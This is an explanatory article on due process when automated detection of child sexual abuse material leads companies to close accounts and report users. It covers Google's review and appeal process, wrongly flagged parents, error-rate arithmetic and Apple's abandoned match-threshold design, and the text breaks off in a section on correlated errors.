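# Due process when automated systems close accounts and report users to the police

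## How an automated flag becomes a closed account or a police report

Email providers, cloud storage services, social networks and chat apps use software to look for material and behaviour that the law or their own rules forbid. When the software flags something, the company may remove a file, restrict the user, close the account permanently or send the user's details to the authorities. Some of the users affected did nothing wrong. Due process is the legal idea that an institution owes a person fair treatment when it takes away something important. For online services, this raises questions about what a company should check before it acts, what it should tell the user and who should hear the user's objection.

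The most serious cases involve child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, videos and other depictions of the sexual abuse of children. An innocent person wrongly flagged for CSAM can lose their account and be investigated by the police, while a missed file can leave a child with an abuser. Google has described how it handles CSAM at each step, so it is the main example below.

### From upload to deletion

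In outline, a user uploads a file or sends a message, software flags it, and a person may or may not look at the flag. The company then chooses a penalty, reports the user if the law requires it, notifies the user and hears any appeal. If the appeal fails, it may delete the account's contents.

The software works in one of two ways. One is hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of known forbidden files. Some hashes match only exact copies, and others also match resized or slightly altered copies. About 90% of the imagery Google reported matched known files, according to Google vice-president Jasper (2022) in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*. Many of the hashes come from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which also receives companies' reports and passes them to police. According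 to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list, and by the end of 2025 the centre was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. These reviews matter because an innocent file on the list would trigger a match at every company that relied on it. Jasper wrote that Google reviews each hash again before using it.

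Hash matching cannot find a picture that nobody has listed, so companies also use classifiers, software that scores new material for how likely it is to break a rule. Engineers build a classifier from confirmed examples, and it gives high scores to material that resembles them. The company sets a threshold and acts on material that scores above it. Classifiers can also score text. *Periodic notice Report 3*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes tools that assign a probability to a written message so that people can review the suspicious ones. The chat service Discord ended a trial of such tools because their signals were not accurate enough.

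A classifier can mistake a medical photo for abuse because it works from the content of the file. A close-up of a toddler's infected groin, taken at a nurse's request, may look very similar to an illegal image, and the facts that distinguish them (who took the photo, for whom and why) are not in the picture. According to Jasper, Google designed its system not to flag photos of a child in the bath or the back garden. Parents have still lost accounts over photos taken for a doctor, as described in the next section.

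An innocent file or user that the software flags is a false positive, and precision is the share of flags that are right. The European Commission's report on the *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) suggests how much the two methods differ. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 files that hash matching flagged in 2024, a precision of about 99.5%. Yubo, a social app, reported an error rate of 13% for its detection of new CSAM and grooming (befriending a child for sexual purposes), or a precision of about 87%. The comparison is rough because the companies run different services and calculate differently. Both figures also count an error only when a reviewer rejected the flag, so they miss cases where the reviewer made the same mistake as the software. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all material or users that really breaks the rule. Microsoft identified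 about 26,000 items of CSAM among the 9.6 billion it processed in 2024, or roughly one in 370,000. When violations are that rare, wrongly flagging even a very small share of innocent files can produce many false positives.

Human review here means a decision by a person who sees the evidence and can reject the flag. Google promises this review for all newly identified CSAM before it acts. For files already known to be CSAM, Google describes quality checks on its hash list and internal quality control, which is a weaker commitment to the individual user.

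The company then decides on a penalty. Google may show the user an educational warning, restrict some products or disable the whole account, depending on the nature and severity of the violation. Many services record violations as strikes, each of which counts towards heavier penalties. For a violation it judges severe, a company may instead impose a single-violation ban, which permanently closes the account even if the user has no earlier strikes.

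US law requires American companies that become aware of suspected CSAM to report it to NCMEC. Reports of suspected child sexual exploitation sent to NCMEC are called CyberTips. A CyberTip may include the identities of the user and the child, the file itself and other context. Google sends a supplementary CyberTip if it finds signs of hands-on abuse. Google makes the report when it detects the material, so the report has normally been sent before the user is notified that the account is closed and gets a first chance to respond.

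Google reviews at most two appeals in child-abuse cases and closes any later ones without review. In the Commission's 2024 figures for Google's EU cases, 19 accounts were restored from 216 appeals, an overturn rate of about 9%. Users in the European Union also have rights under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to be given reasons, to appeal and to seek outside review. According to Google's help page *Your account is disabled*, an account becomes eligible for deletion if the appeal fails and nobody takes further action, and users penalised over child abuse may be unable to download any data first.

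Software does the scoring at most steps on this path, and people or fixed rules do the rest. AI agents, which can take actions such as closing an account on their own, could take over any of the steps, including the appeal.

### Why companies scan

Companies use NCMEC's hash list by choice, so the duty to report does not explain why they scan. Scanning produces nearly all of the reports. NCMEC received 21.3 million CyberTips in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files, and members of the public sent fewer than 1% of them. Automated detection found 99.57% of the content that Google reported in the second half of 2025, according to *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026). Tools from Thorn, a child-safety charity, processed about 1.1 trillion files for 86 companies in six months and found about 1.4 million suspected CSAM files among them, according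 to its *2026 mid-year update* (2026).

Platforms in the EU scan private messages under a temporary exemption from privacy law. When the exemption was missing for some months from December 2020, CyberTips concerning the EU fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC. The exemption lapsed again in April 2026, and in July the Council of the EU announced its return until April 2028, but not for certain end-to-end encrypted messages.

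The number of reports is a poor measure of how many children were helped. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had found suspected CSAM in data for training AI, and those reports contained nothing police could act on. Fewer than half of the reported images were unique. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

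Some reports do lead police to abused children, however. Google describes a CyberTip about a single known file. Police then found that the file's owner was abusing children in their care and providing them to others, and three children were rescued. In another case, an account holder had paid for videos of the abuse of boys, and police identified and protected several dozen boys. Google chose these examples, so they cannot show how often a report ends this way. The first shows why companies hesitate to treat one matched file as trivial.

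Online platforms' referrals to the National Crime Agency, which handles them for the UK, reached almost 100,000 in 2025, four times as many as six years earlier. The agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*, from February 2026, reports that in one week in January police arrested 252 people, charged 118 and safeguarded 407 children. Those totals cover all policing of child sexual abuse, and the agency does not separate out the cases that began with a platform's report.

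### What due process requires

The modern American outline of due process comes from disputes over public benefits. New York City had cut off welfare payments without letting recipients appear before the official who made the final decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had to hear recipients before stopping their payments. The city had to give them timely notice with detailed reasons, an effective chance to answer, and an impartial decision-maker who had not taken part in the decision under review. The Court was concerned that stopping the money during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits".

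How much procedure a person should get in other situations is the subject of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had concluded that Eldridge, who received disability benefits, was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons, he replied in writing, and the payments stopped. He argued that he should have had a full hearing beforehand. The Court weighed three factors:

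1. the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how far an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguard would take.

One can write this as an inequality. A safeguard is worth having when Δp × L > C, where L is the person's loss, Δp is how much the safeguard lowers the chance of a wrongful loss, and C is the safeguard's cost per case. The Court gave no such formula and warned that financial cost alone does not settle the matter.

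Eldridge lost, six votes to two. If he had won his later appeal, he would have received full back payment, and disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on need. The agency's decision rested mostly on doctors' written reports, which he could read and answer on paper, so the majority thought an oral hearing would prevent few errors. Hearings for everyone would also have been expensive. Eldridge's supporters pointed to how often the agency reversed itself on appeal, but the figures before the Court ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which cases were counted, and the majority gave them limited weight. Back payment does not repair the harm that Justice Brennan described in his dissent. Eldridge's home had gone into foreclosure, the family had lost its furniture, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

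### The test applied to a closed email account

The Constitution binds governments, not companies, so Google can be compared against the test but isn't legally bound by it. The test is still useful because it separates considerations that arguments about wrongful bans tend to treat as one.

A person whose Google account is closed can no longer open the email or other files kept there, or use "Sign in with Google" to log in to other companies' services. Messages from a bank, an employer or a hospital keep arriving in an inbox the user cannot open. Google reinstates an account after a successful appeal, but this cannot undo a missed deadline, and the loss grows the longer the user waits.

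The risk of error depends on the kind of flag. When a file matches the hash list, reviewing the file again will rarely change the outcome. But even a correct match doesn't show who put the file in the account, so it is still worth hearing from a user whose account was hijacked. The user's answer matters much more when a classifier flags a new image, because evidence such as a doctor's request for the photo is not in the file. In 2022, Google moved some way towards considering such evidence when Jasper announced that users would be able to support an appeal with documents from independent professionals.

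Further review takes reviewers' time, strains the people who must look at such images, and risks dangerous delay. An abuser who receives a warning can destroy evidence or continue the abuse. This is a strong reason not to give advance notice, but a weak reason to deny a prompt hearing after the company has frozen the account and kept its contents. Appeals also do not seem too numerous to hear with care. Google received 216 from EU users in 2024, which is very few for a company of its size, though the figure covers only email and messaging services in one region.

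So the test would let a company freeze the account at once, but the company would have to give reasons quickly, have someone new review the user's answer, and delete nothing until that review is over. The freeze would also have to be short, for the reason Brennan gave.

### Penalties that nobody can take back

Much of the majority's reasoning in *Mathews* rested on the possibility of making the person whole later through back payment. A penalty is reversible if the company can lift it and restore the user's data, access and standing. Deletion most clearly fails that test, especially when the user could not download a copy of the data.

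A user whose closed account included phone service can also lose their phone number. Carriers in the United States must hold a residential number for at least 45 days after permanent disconnection and for no more than 90, according to *Reminder of 45-Day Minimum Aging Period for Numbers* (2022), a notice from NANPA, which administers the numbers. After that, the number can pass to another customer. If the user wins an appeal in the fourth month, a stranger may already be receiving the login codes that other services send by text.

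Police cannot undo an arrest or a home search, whatever they conclude afterwards, and they may keep records about a person they no longer suspect. According to *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022), a release from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), Irish police judged that 471 of the 4,192 referrals they received from NCMEC in 2020, about 11%, were not child abuse material. They listed children playing on a beach among the kinds of content they would not pursue. They still kept the suspect's email address, screen name and internet address from every referral. An official in the force's data protection unit advised that there might be no legal basis for this in clear cases of innocent material. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the police said they kept the details for intelligence, in case more information about the same person arrived later.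 People whose details are kept this way have no penalty to appeal and may never learn that the record exists.

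## Parents reported over photos taken for a doctor

In February 2021, Google closed the accounts of two American fathers and reported them for suspected child sexual abuse. Each man had photographed his young son's infected genitals, and medical staff had asked for the pictures. Police investigated both men and cleared them, but neither got his account back. Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies them only as Mark and Cassio. Mark's case is unusually well documented because Hill saw his photos and quoted from the police report on him.

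### Mark in San Francisco

On a Friday night, Mark, a stay-at-home father, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and hurting. He took photos with his Android phone to track the swelling. His wife called an advice nurse at their health care provider, who booked a video consultation for the next morning and asked for photos in advance. She used Mark's phone to text several close-ups to her iPhone, then uploaded them to the provider's messaging system. Mark's hand was visible in one photo, helping to show the swelling. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which quickly cleared up the infection.

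Mark's phone also backed up its photos to Google's cloud, where Google's classifier for new CSAM flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account, citing "harmful content" that "might be illegal" and linking to a list of possible reasons that included child sexual abuse. Mark remembered the infection and guessed what had happened. He had once worked as a software engineer on an automated tool for taking down videos and knew that people often check such decisions, so he expected a person to sort the matter out. He asked for a review and explained the infection. A few days later Google refused without giving a reason.

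Within a week of the photos, the San Francisco police had served search warrants on Google and on Mark's internet provider. They asked Google for everything in his account, including searches, location history, messages, documents, photos and videos. Mark knew nothing of this until December 2021, when the police mailed him copies of the warrants.

Mark called the investigator, Nicholas Hillard, who had closed the case after concluding "that no crime occurred". Hillard had tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark asked him to tell Google that he was innocent, and Hillard replied that there was nothing he could do. Mark then appealed to Google again with the police report. Google refused a second time, and around June 2022 it notified him that it was permanently deleting the account. He talked to a lawyer about suing and decided a lawsuit was probably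 not worth $7,000.

Mark lost more than a decade of emails and photos, the contact details of friends and former colleagues, and his record of his son's first years. His phone plan was with Google Fi, Google's mobile service, so he lost his number too. Other companies sent security codes to that number or to his Gmail address, so he could not sign in to many of his other accounts.

### Cassio in Houston

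Cassio's trouble began a day after Mark's. He had photographed his son's infection at a pediatrician's request and sent the pictures to his wife through Google's chat service. His Android phone had also backed them up to Google Photos. He was buying a house when Google disabled his Gmail account. When he asked his mortgage broker to use a different email address, the broker became suspicious, and Cassio's estate agent had to vouch for him.

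In autumn 2021 a Houston detective called Cassio in to the police station. Cassio showed him his messages with the pediatrician, and the detective quickly cleared him. Google still kept his ten-year-old account closed, although he paid for its web services. A support representative told him that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's rule against exploiting children.

### Google's defence

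A human moderator would also have checked each image the software flagged against the US legal definition of CSAM. Once a moderator confirms a flag, Google searches the account for more material. In Mark's case, it found a video from six months earlier of a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could not remember the video and could no longer open it, but he told Hill that it sounded like a morning when he had filmed his wife and son in bed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected that Google's employees had gone through his entire collection of family and friend photos, not just the flagged one.

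Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, told Hill that the reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in Mark's photos. She said the company had consulted pediatricians so that reviewers would understand conditions that might appear in medical pictures. Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents' Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse* quotes a statement in which Google said its team reviews every appeal and reinstates an account "if an error has been made". A spokeswoman told Hill the company stood by both decisions even though the police had cleared the men.

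Lilley's explanation shows that the reviewers were looking for redness, but Mark was documenting a swelling, so the absence of redness is weak evidence about why he took the photos. The purpose of a photo also matters in law, and a reviewer who sees only the picture can't establish it. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about child pornography crimes, agreed with the police that medical images do not qualify as abuse material, because nobody abuses the child and the reason for taking them is not sexual.

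Dave Willner, who worked in trust and safety at several large technology companies, points out that paedophiles collect and share photos that parents took innocently. That is a good reason to remove a naked picture of a child from a public service, but a much weaker reason to shut a father out of his email when he sent the pictures only to his wife. Hessick speculated that Google refuses these people its services because that is easier than deciding which photos of children are appropriate.

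### Which safeguards could have caught the error

Suzanne Haney, who chaired the American Academy of Pediatrics' council on child abuse, advised parents not to photograph their children's genitals even when a doctor asks. Parents who have to take such pictures, she said, should avoid uploading them and delete them immediately. Following this advice would have spared both fathers, but parents have to know about the risk, and Haney thought that most doctors did not know either. Parents can also easily forget that their phones back up photos. A Google spokeswoman told Hill that the company scans only after an "affirmative action" by the user, and she counted a phone's backup as one.

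A better classifier would probably not have helped Mark. Google had already trained its software on innocent pictures as well as illegal ones. Mark's photos were explicit close-ups of a child's genitals, and Hill, who sympathized with him, found the decision to flag them understandable. Raising the threshold to let them through would also have let through abuse images that look similar.

The first human review was the main safeguard, and it failed in both cases. Its weakness was that nobody asked the fathers anything before Google penalized them. Google's rules now allow reviewers to consider surrounding content and other information in the account when they choose a penalty. That might have helped Cassio if his messages to his wife mentioned the doctor. It would probably have done less for Mark, because his wife sent the pictures from her own phone through the clinic's system. The useful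 safeguard for him would have been to ask about the photos and let him reply with a note from the doctor.

NCMEC could also have stopped the reports, since its staff evaluate them before deciding whether to refer a case to the police. Fallon McNulty, who managed its CyberTipline, told Hill that staff escalate images they have not seen before, because the child may still be in danger. In 2021 NCMEC alerted authorities to over 4,260 potential new child victims, including the sons of Mark and Cassio. Giving new images priority makes sense for finding abused children, but it also means that a wrongly flagged family photo is likely to be treated as urgent, because it is new. Mark's wife deleted the pictures from her iPhone, fearing they would end up on the shared hash list and Apple would flag her account too.

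The police were the first to correctly clear the parents. They had far more evidence than Google's reviewers, and in Cassio's case they talked to the suspect. But the police investigation came late and was itself a serious intrusion. EFF noted that officers who search a whole account may find evidence of unrelated offences, such as drug use, and pursue those. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told Hill that in a worse case a parent could lose custody of a child.

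The police's conclusion had no effect on Google because neither side had a procedure for acting on it. One safeguard would be to require Google to review an account again when the police close the case. Google could still reach a different conclusion, since its policies can forbid things that are not crimes, but it would have to say what the user did wrong.

Google had not told Mark that the video was part of the case, so in his appeal he explained the infection but could not explain the video. Detailed notice, of the kind required in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, would have let him answer the whole accusation. Google's response to his last appeal is harder to excuse, because by then he had a police report that cleared him and Google still conceded nothing.

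Google's current limit of two reviews could make this problem worse. Mark first appealed within days, and the police letter arrived ten months later. A user who uses both reviews in the first few weeks has none left when the police close the case. Google promises that "a Google reviewer" will re-evaluate the second appeal, but it does not promise that this person will be new to the case.

A copy of their data would have limited the damage to the two fathers even after every review had failed. In August 2021, six months after locking them out, Google added to its policy on disabled accounts a list of violations for which users may be unable to download their data, according to the policy's change log. Jason Scott, a digital archivist, has argued that the law should require companies to return users' data even after a rule violation. A company can't return a file that it believes to be CSAM,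 but it could still return the user's contacts or calendar.

When Hill's article appeared, the San Francisco police still had the contents of Mark's account on a thumb drive, and he was trying to get a copy. According to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, Hill later confirmed that neither father recovered his account and that one retrieved some of the data Google had given the police.

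### Cases after Google changed its appeals

In October 2022, two months after Hill's article, Jasper wrote that Google would let users submit documents from law enforcement agencies, as well as from professionals, when they appealed. The company was also working on giving more detailed reasons for suspensions. Mark had already sent Google a police report, so the change to appeals would matter for someone like him only if reviewers gave such a document more weight.

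Another case came to light that December. A mother in Colorado had lost her account, and in August Google had refused to reconsider. She learned why only weeks later, when her nine-year-old son confessed that he had used her old smartphone to upload a YouTube video of himself dancing naked. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (Tsai, 2023) quotes Hill's follow-up article on the case. Google restored the account after four months, after The New York Times had raised the case, but did not tell her that it was working again.

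A similar case in 2023 gives some idea of how the new process worked. Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in New South Wales, Australia, let her seven-year-old twins use a tablet logged in to her Google account. A classmate dared one of them to make a "nudie video", and in September he uploaded a video of his bottom to YouTube. Software flagged it within minutes, an employee confirmed the violation, and Google reported it to NCMEC. Watkins lost her photos, documents and email, including her work schedule and bank statements, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished.

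The notice had improved, because Google told Watkins that the reason was child exploitation. She could answer the accusation, and she explained that her sons thought "butts are funny" and had uploaded the video themselves. Google still denied her repeated appeals. Customer service agents, whom she could reach because she paid for her account, told her that the video broke the rules even if it was a child's oblivious act. After more than a month she wrote to The New York Times. A day after a reporter asked about the account, Google restored it and said it understood that the video "was not uploaded maliciously". When the newspaper asked how other users could challenge a refused appeal, the company had no answer.

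Google's explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier cases. If the lack of malice was a reason to restore Watkins's account, it was also a reason to restore Mark's and Cassio's, since the police had found no crime in either case. The public record doesn't show whether Google changed its policy in between or applied a rule about intent only when someone senior looked at the case.

The case of Mark Russo, an independent app developer, also raised the question of intent. Unlike the fathers' photos, the material in his account was illegal. Russo was building an app that detects nude images on the user's own device, and he wanted to test it on NudeNet, a public collection of more than 700,000 images. Developers often use it to train software that recognises nudity, according to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*.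 Russo unzipped it into his Google Drive, and on 31 July 2025 Google locked him out. He lost his Gmail account of 14 years and the Google services that ran his apps and earned money from them, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

Russo appealed the same day, explaining that the images came from a research dataset he had believed contained only adults. Google rejected this appeal and a second one. Meanwhile, he reported the dataset to NCMEC and to the Canadian centre, whose analysts found more than 120 images of identified or known victims in it. The website that hosted the dataset then removed it. Google reinstated Russo later, after 404 Media asked about the case. A spokesperson conceded that Google's review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious".

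The flag was correct, so checking the images more carefully would not have helped Russo, but asking how the files came to be there could have caught the mistake. The circumstances suggested an answer, since the illegal images were a tiny share of a well-known dataset that more than 250 academic works had cited or used. Russo had also told Google on the first day where the files came from.

More recent complaints are harder to assess because nobody appears to have checked them against police records or Google's files. In February 2026 PiunikaWeb (2026) collected posts from Reddit users who said that Google had closed their accounts over ordinary family pictures. One user said that Google took less than ten minutes to reject an appeal about a backup containing old baptism and swimming pool photos. Another, a freelancer who had backed up 6,000 photos of a niece and nephews, reported getting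 the account back within a day of a second appeal. The freelancer had asked for a human specialist and pointed to videos from the day the niece was born. These stories are useful mainly as a sign that a second appeal can succeed without a journalist's help.

A family in the UK complained in April 2026 that Google had locked the whole household out of their accounts over one teenager's sexual conversation with its Gemini Live voice assistant. According to Android Authority's *Family claims teenager's X-rated Gemini Live encounter got whole household's Google accounts* (2026), Google first banned only the teenager's account, then locked out the parents and siblings over the following days. Google disputes the extent of the bans, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Triggers Family-Wide Account Ban After Minor's Misuse* (2026).

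Publicity still seems to help people get their accounts back faster. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes how a developer named Noah lost his Google account in late November 2026 and posted a screenshot that millions of people saw. A Google DeepMind employee publicly promised to fix it, and Noah had the account back within a day. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part". A system that looks for hijacked accounts had caused it, so the case did not involve child abuse and probably required less careful review.

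### What these cases can show

Google restored three of the five accounts in the press cases about child abuse material, those of the Colorado mother, Watkins and Russo, each time after a journalist had contacted the company. Some appeals to Google do succeed, according to the European Commission's figures, but people whose first appeal succeeds have little reason to write to a newspaper, so the press cases would tend to leave them out.

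The two known cases are a minimum, and we cannot tell from them how often Google makes such mistakes. Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, thought there could be tens, hundreds or thousands more. He speculated that most people whom a company wrongly flags for child abuse would not publicise it, because the accusation is so damaging. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. If one closure in a thousand had been wrong, about 270 people would have been in the fathers' position, and journalists could easily have found only two of them. Estimating the rate requires checking a sample of flags.

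Google accused the two fathers within a day of each other in February 2021, and EFF suggested that Google's software or its reviewers might have had a particular fault at the time. That is possible, but Google was closing about 740 accounts a day over child abuse material that year, so two mistakes so close together need no special explanation.

Individual stories are also hard to check because guilty people claim to be innocent too. The law restricts who may view the images, which makes claims about them hard to verify, as the reporter on Russo's case explained in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*. The fathers' cases are strong because the police had reviewed the evidence and found no crime, and Russo's and Watkins's are strong because Google accepted that they had meant no harm.

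A single well-documented case can still show that a safeguard does not work as intended. Google had human reviewers, advice from pediatricians and an appeal process, and none of these led it to restore Mark's account. Watkins told Google in her appeal that her young son had uploaded the video, and it rejected the appeal. It accepted the same explanation a day after a reporter's inquiry, so a lack of information can't explain the earlier refusals.

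## Setting the threshold: how many innocent people a detector flags

Google's classifier scored the two fathers' photos above its threshold, which led to everything else that happened to them. Lowering the threshold finds more abuse but also flags more innocent people, and a short calculation shows how many to expect.

### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

Three numbers determine a detector's precision:

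- b, the base rate, is the share of files that are unlawful;
- d, the detection rate, is the share of unlawful files that the detector flags;
- f, the false-positive rate, is the share of innocent files that the detector flags.

Precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In a hypothetical example, a service scans a billion photos, of which 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are unlawful. The detector finds 90% of the unlawful photos, or 9,000. It also wrongly flags 0.01% of the almost one billion innocent photos, or about 100,000. Its precision, the share of flagged photos that are unlawful, is 9,000 ÷ 109,000, or about 8%. A reviewer would have to open about 12 flagged photos to find an unlawful one.

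The false-positive rate is easily confused with the chance that a flagged user is innocent. In the example, the first is 0.01% and the second is about 92%. The European Commission's 2025 report on voluntary scanning confuses the false-positive rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct. It describes a classifier from Thorn that can run at 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". By the formula, both figures can be true at once only if at least one file in eleven is abuse material. That might be true of a test set, but Microsoft identified only about one item in 370,000 on its services as CSAM. At that share, a 0.1% false-positive rate would mean about 370 wrong flags for every right one. Microsoft counted only what it found, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be tens of thousands of times higher for both figures to hold.

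### Two ways to raise precision

The company in the example could set a stricter threshold, at which the detector finds 60% of unlawful photos and flags one in a million innocent photos. It could also keep the original threshold and add a second check, by a person or by different software, that keeps 98% of the correct flags and rejects 95% of the wrong ones.

| Setting | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Unlawful photos missed |
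|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% | 1,000 |
| Stricter threshold | 6,000 | 1,000 | 86% | 4,000 |
| Original threshold and second check | 8,820 | 5,000 | 64% | 1,180 |
| Stricter threshold and second check | 5,880 | 50 | 99% | 4,120 |

The stricter threshold misses 3,000 more unlawful photos, and some of those may show a child who is still being abused. The second check misses only 180 more, but it requires examining 109,000 photos, most of them private pictures belonging to people who did nothing wrong. It also leaves 5,000 innocent photos flagged.

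The 95% figure assumes that the second check does not repeat the detector's mistakes. If reviewers find the same photos suspicious for the same reasons and reject only 40% of the wrong flags, 60,000 remain and precision rises only to about 13%. The next section covers how accurate human reviewers are.

A threshold that works for one company may fail at another. LinkedIn processed more than 24 million images and videos from the EU in 2024 and found one image of CSAM. A detector that flagged one in every million innocent files would have given LinkedIn about 24 false flags and at most one correct one, a precision of at most about 4%. The same false-positive rate gave a precision of 86% in the example, where unlawful files were far more common.

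### What companies reported in the EU

Companies that scan private messages in the EU must publish figures on their errors. The Commission compared the figures from five companies for 2023 and 2024. The companies had not used the standard reporting form, which they said came too late.

| Company | Error rate, 2023 and 2024 | What the company counted | Appeals, 2023 and 2024 | Restored, 2023 and 2024 |
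|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% and 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers rejected, as a share of all hash matches | 297 and 216 | 10 and 19 accounts |
| LinkedIn | 0% and 0% | Reversed account actions, as a share of appeals | 0 and 1 | None reported |
| Meta | 0.32% and 0.12% | Restored items and reversed account actions, as a share of all items it acted on | About 254,500 and 76,900 | About 11,600 and 1,800 items |
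| Microsoft | None | Too little data for a rate | 0 and 0 | None reported |
| Yubo | 20% and 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action, as a share of flags | 1,159 and 31 | About 50 and 0 accounts |

None of these is a false-positive rate, because no company divided its wrong flags by the number of innocent files it scanned. Google's and Yubo's rates come closest to the share of flags that were wrong (100% minus the precision).

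Google's rate covers only hash matching. In 2024, subtracting the 10 matches that its reviewers rejected leaves 1,824, the number of CSAM items Google reported. The 2023 figures add up the same way. Google's EU figures therefore seem to include nothing found by its classifier for new material, although the Commission lists Google among the companies that use one. The figures don't measure how often Google repeats the mistake it made with Mark and Cassio.

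Even in hash matching, errors seem more likely to come from mistakes on the hash lists and disagreements over borderline images than from chance. Tests of PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, suggest at most one false match in 50 billion, so ten false matches would take at least 500 billion files. Google's rate may be higher, because it also uses other tools and its settings may be looser.

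Google restored 19 accounts in 2024, more than the number of matches its reviewers had rejected. Some restorations may have corrected reviewers' mistakes, and others may have involved hijacked accounts. The Commission could not tell, because the companies did not give their reasons for restoring accounts.

Meta's error rate includes only the mistakes that Meta later corrected. In 2024 users appealed only about 5% of the items it acted on, and if a wrongly flagged user gave up, the flag would count as correct. Meta's rate is therefore probably too low, though nobody can tell by how much. Microsoft received no appeals but still reversed its decisions on 34 items, so some mistakes come to light without an appeal. LinkedIn's rate of zero means very little, because the company had found only three images in two years and based its rate on zero appeals.

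Yubo's rate is the highest but also the most useful, because it covers judgements about conversations and new images. According to Yubo's *CSAM EU Reporting obligations*, the 20% rate for 2023 applied to its grooming detector, while moderation of nudity, which can lead moderators to CSAM, was about 90% accurate. Yubo said that a policy change might have affected the figures while moderators were learning it, so some of the apparent errors may come from moderators rather than the software.

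Yubo suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU in 2023. It classed 6,780 of those cases as grooming or sexual exploitation and 940 as CSAM. Only two of the cases involved files on a hash list, so almost all the suspensions depended on a judgement about new content. Yubo estimated the figure of 1,159 appeals by assuming that 23% of its 8,400 appeals worldwide came from the EU and that 60% of those concerned child safety. The fall to 31 appeals in 2024, when Yubo still identified 4,484 cases, is probably due to a different counting method.

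The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to settle whether the scanning was proportionate, although it saw no sign that it was disproportionate.

### Apple's rule of thirty matches

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, that would have ignored a single match altogether. Apple (2021) set out the design in a security review:

1. The user's device would compare the hash of each photo with a list of known CSAM before uploading it, and would attach the encrypted result.
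2. Apple's servers could read the results only after an account had passed a set number of matches, initially 30.
3. A second, independent hash would check the matching photos again.
4. Apple's reviewers would look at low-resolution copies. If they confirmed CSAM, they would close the account and report the user to NCMEC.

The user could then appeal, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021). Apple would also use only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently, so one organisation's mistake or one government's pressure would not be enough to put an innocent picture on the list.

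Apple compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

Requiring several matches greatly reduces the number of innocent people flagged. Suppose a user has 100,000 innocent photos, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 10%, of at least two about 0.5%, and of at least five less than one in ten million. Among a million such users, a threshold of one match would flag about 95,000 innocent people, and a threshold of five would probably flag none. Apple's threshold of 30 is much stricter than this user needs because Apple assumed that every library was larger than the largest one it stored. With the same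 error rate and independent errors, a threshold of 30 gives a one-in-a-trillion risk of a false flag for a library of roughly six million photos.

Because of this protection, Apple would have learned nothing about a user with 20 known abuse images. Hash matching detects only known images, so Apple would also have missed people who made new ones.

Apple paused the plan a month later after public protests. It dropped the plan in December 2022, on the day it announced end-to-end encryption for iCloud Photos, according to MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, gave the company's fullest explanation in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that had criticised the decision. Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reprints the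 letter. Neuenschwander argued that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new ways in, and that governments might want to extend it to political or religious material. No choice of threshold could address these objections, because they concern the scanning itself.

He also wrote that scanning on other platforms had harmed innocent people who shared "perfectly normal and appropriate pictures of their babies". This is a strong argument against classifiers but a weak one against Apple's plan, because a new family photo is not on any list and could match only by chance. The threshold was meant to guard against such chance matches.

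Companies that do scan could still copy parts of the design. Apple promised to publish the threshold and let users check it on their own devices, and it disclosed its test results before launch. The Commission's report does not give a threshold for any of the five companies.

### Errors that fall on the same people

Apple's calculation assumes that false matches are independent, which is doubtful even for hashes. Similar pictures get the same hash by design, so if one photo of a scene matches by mistake, others taken seconds later may match too.

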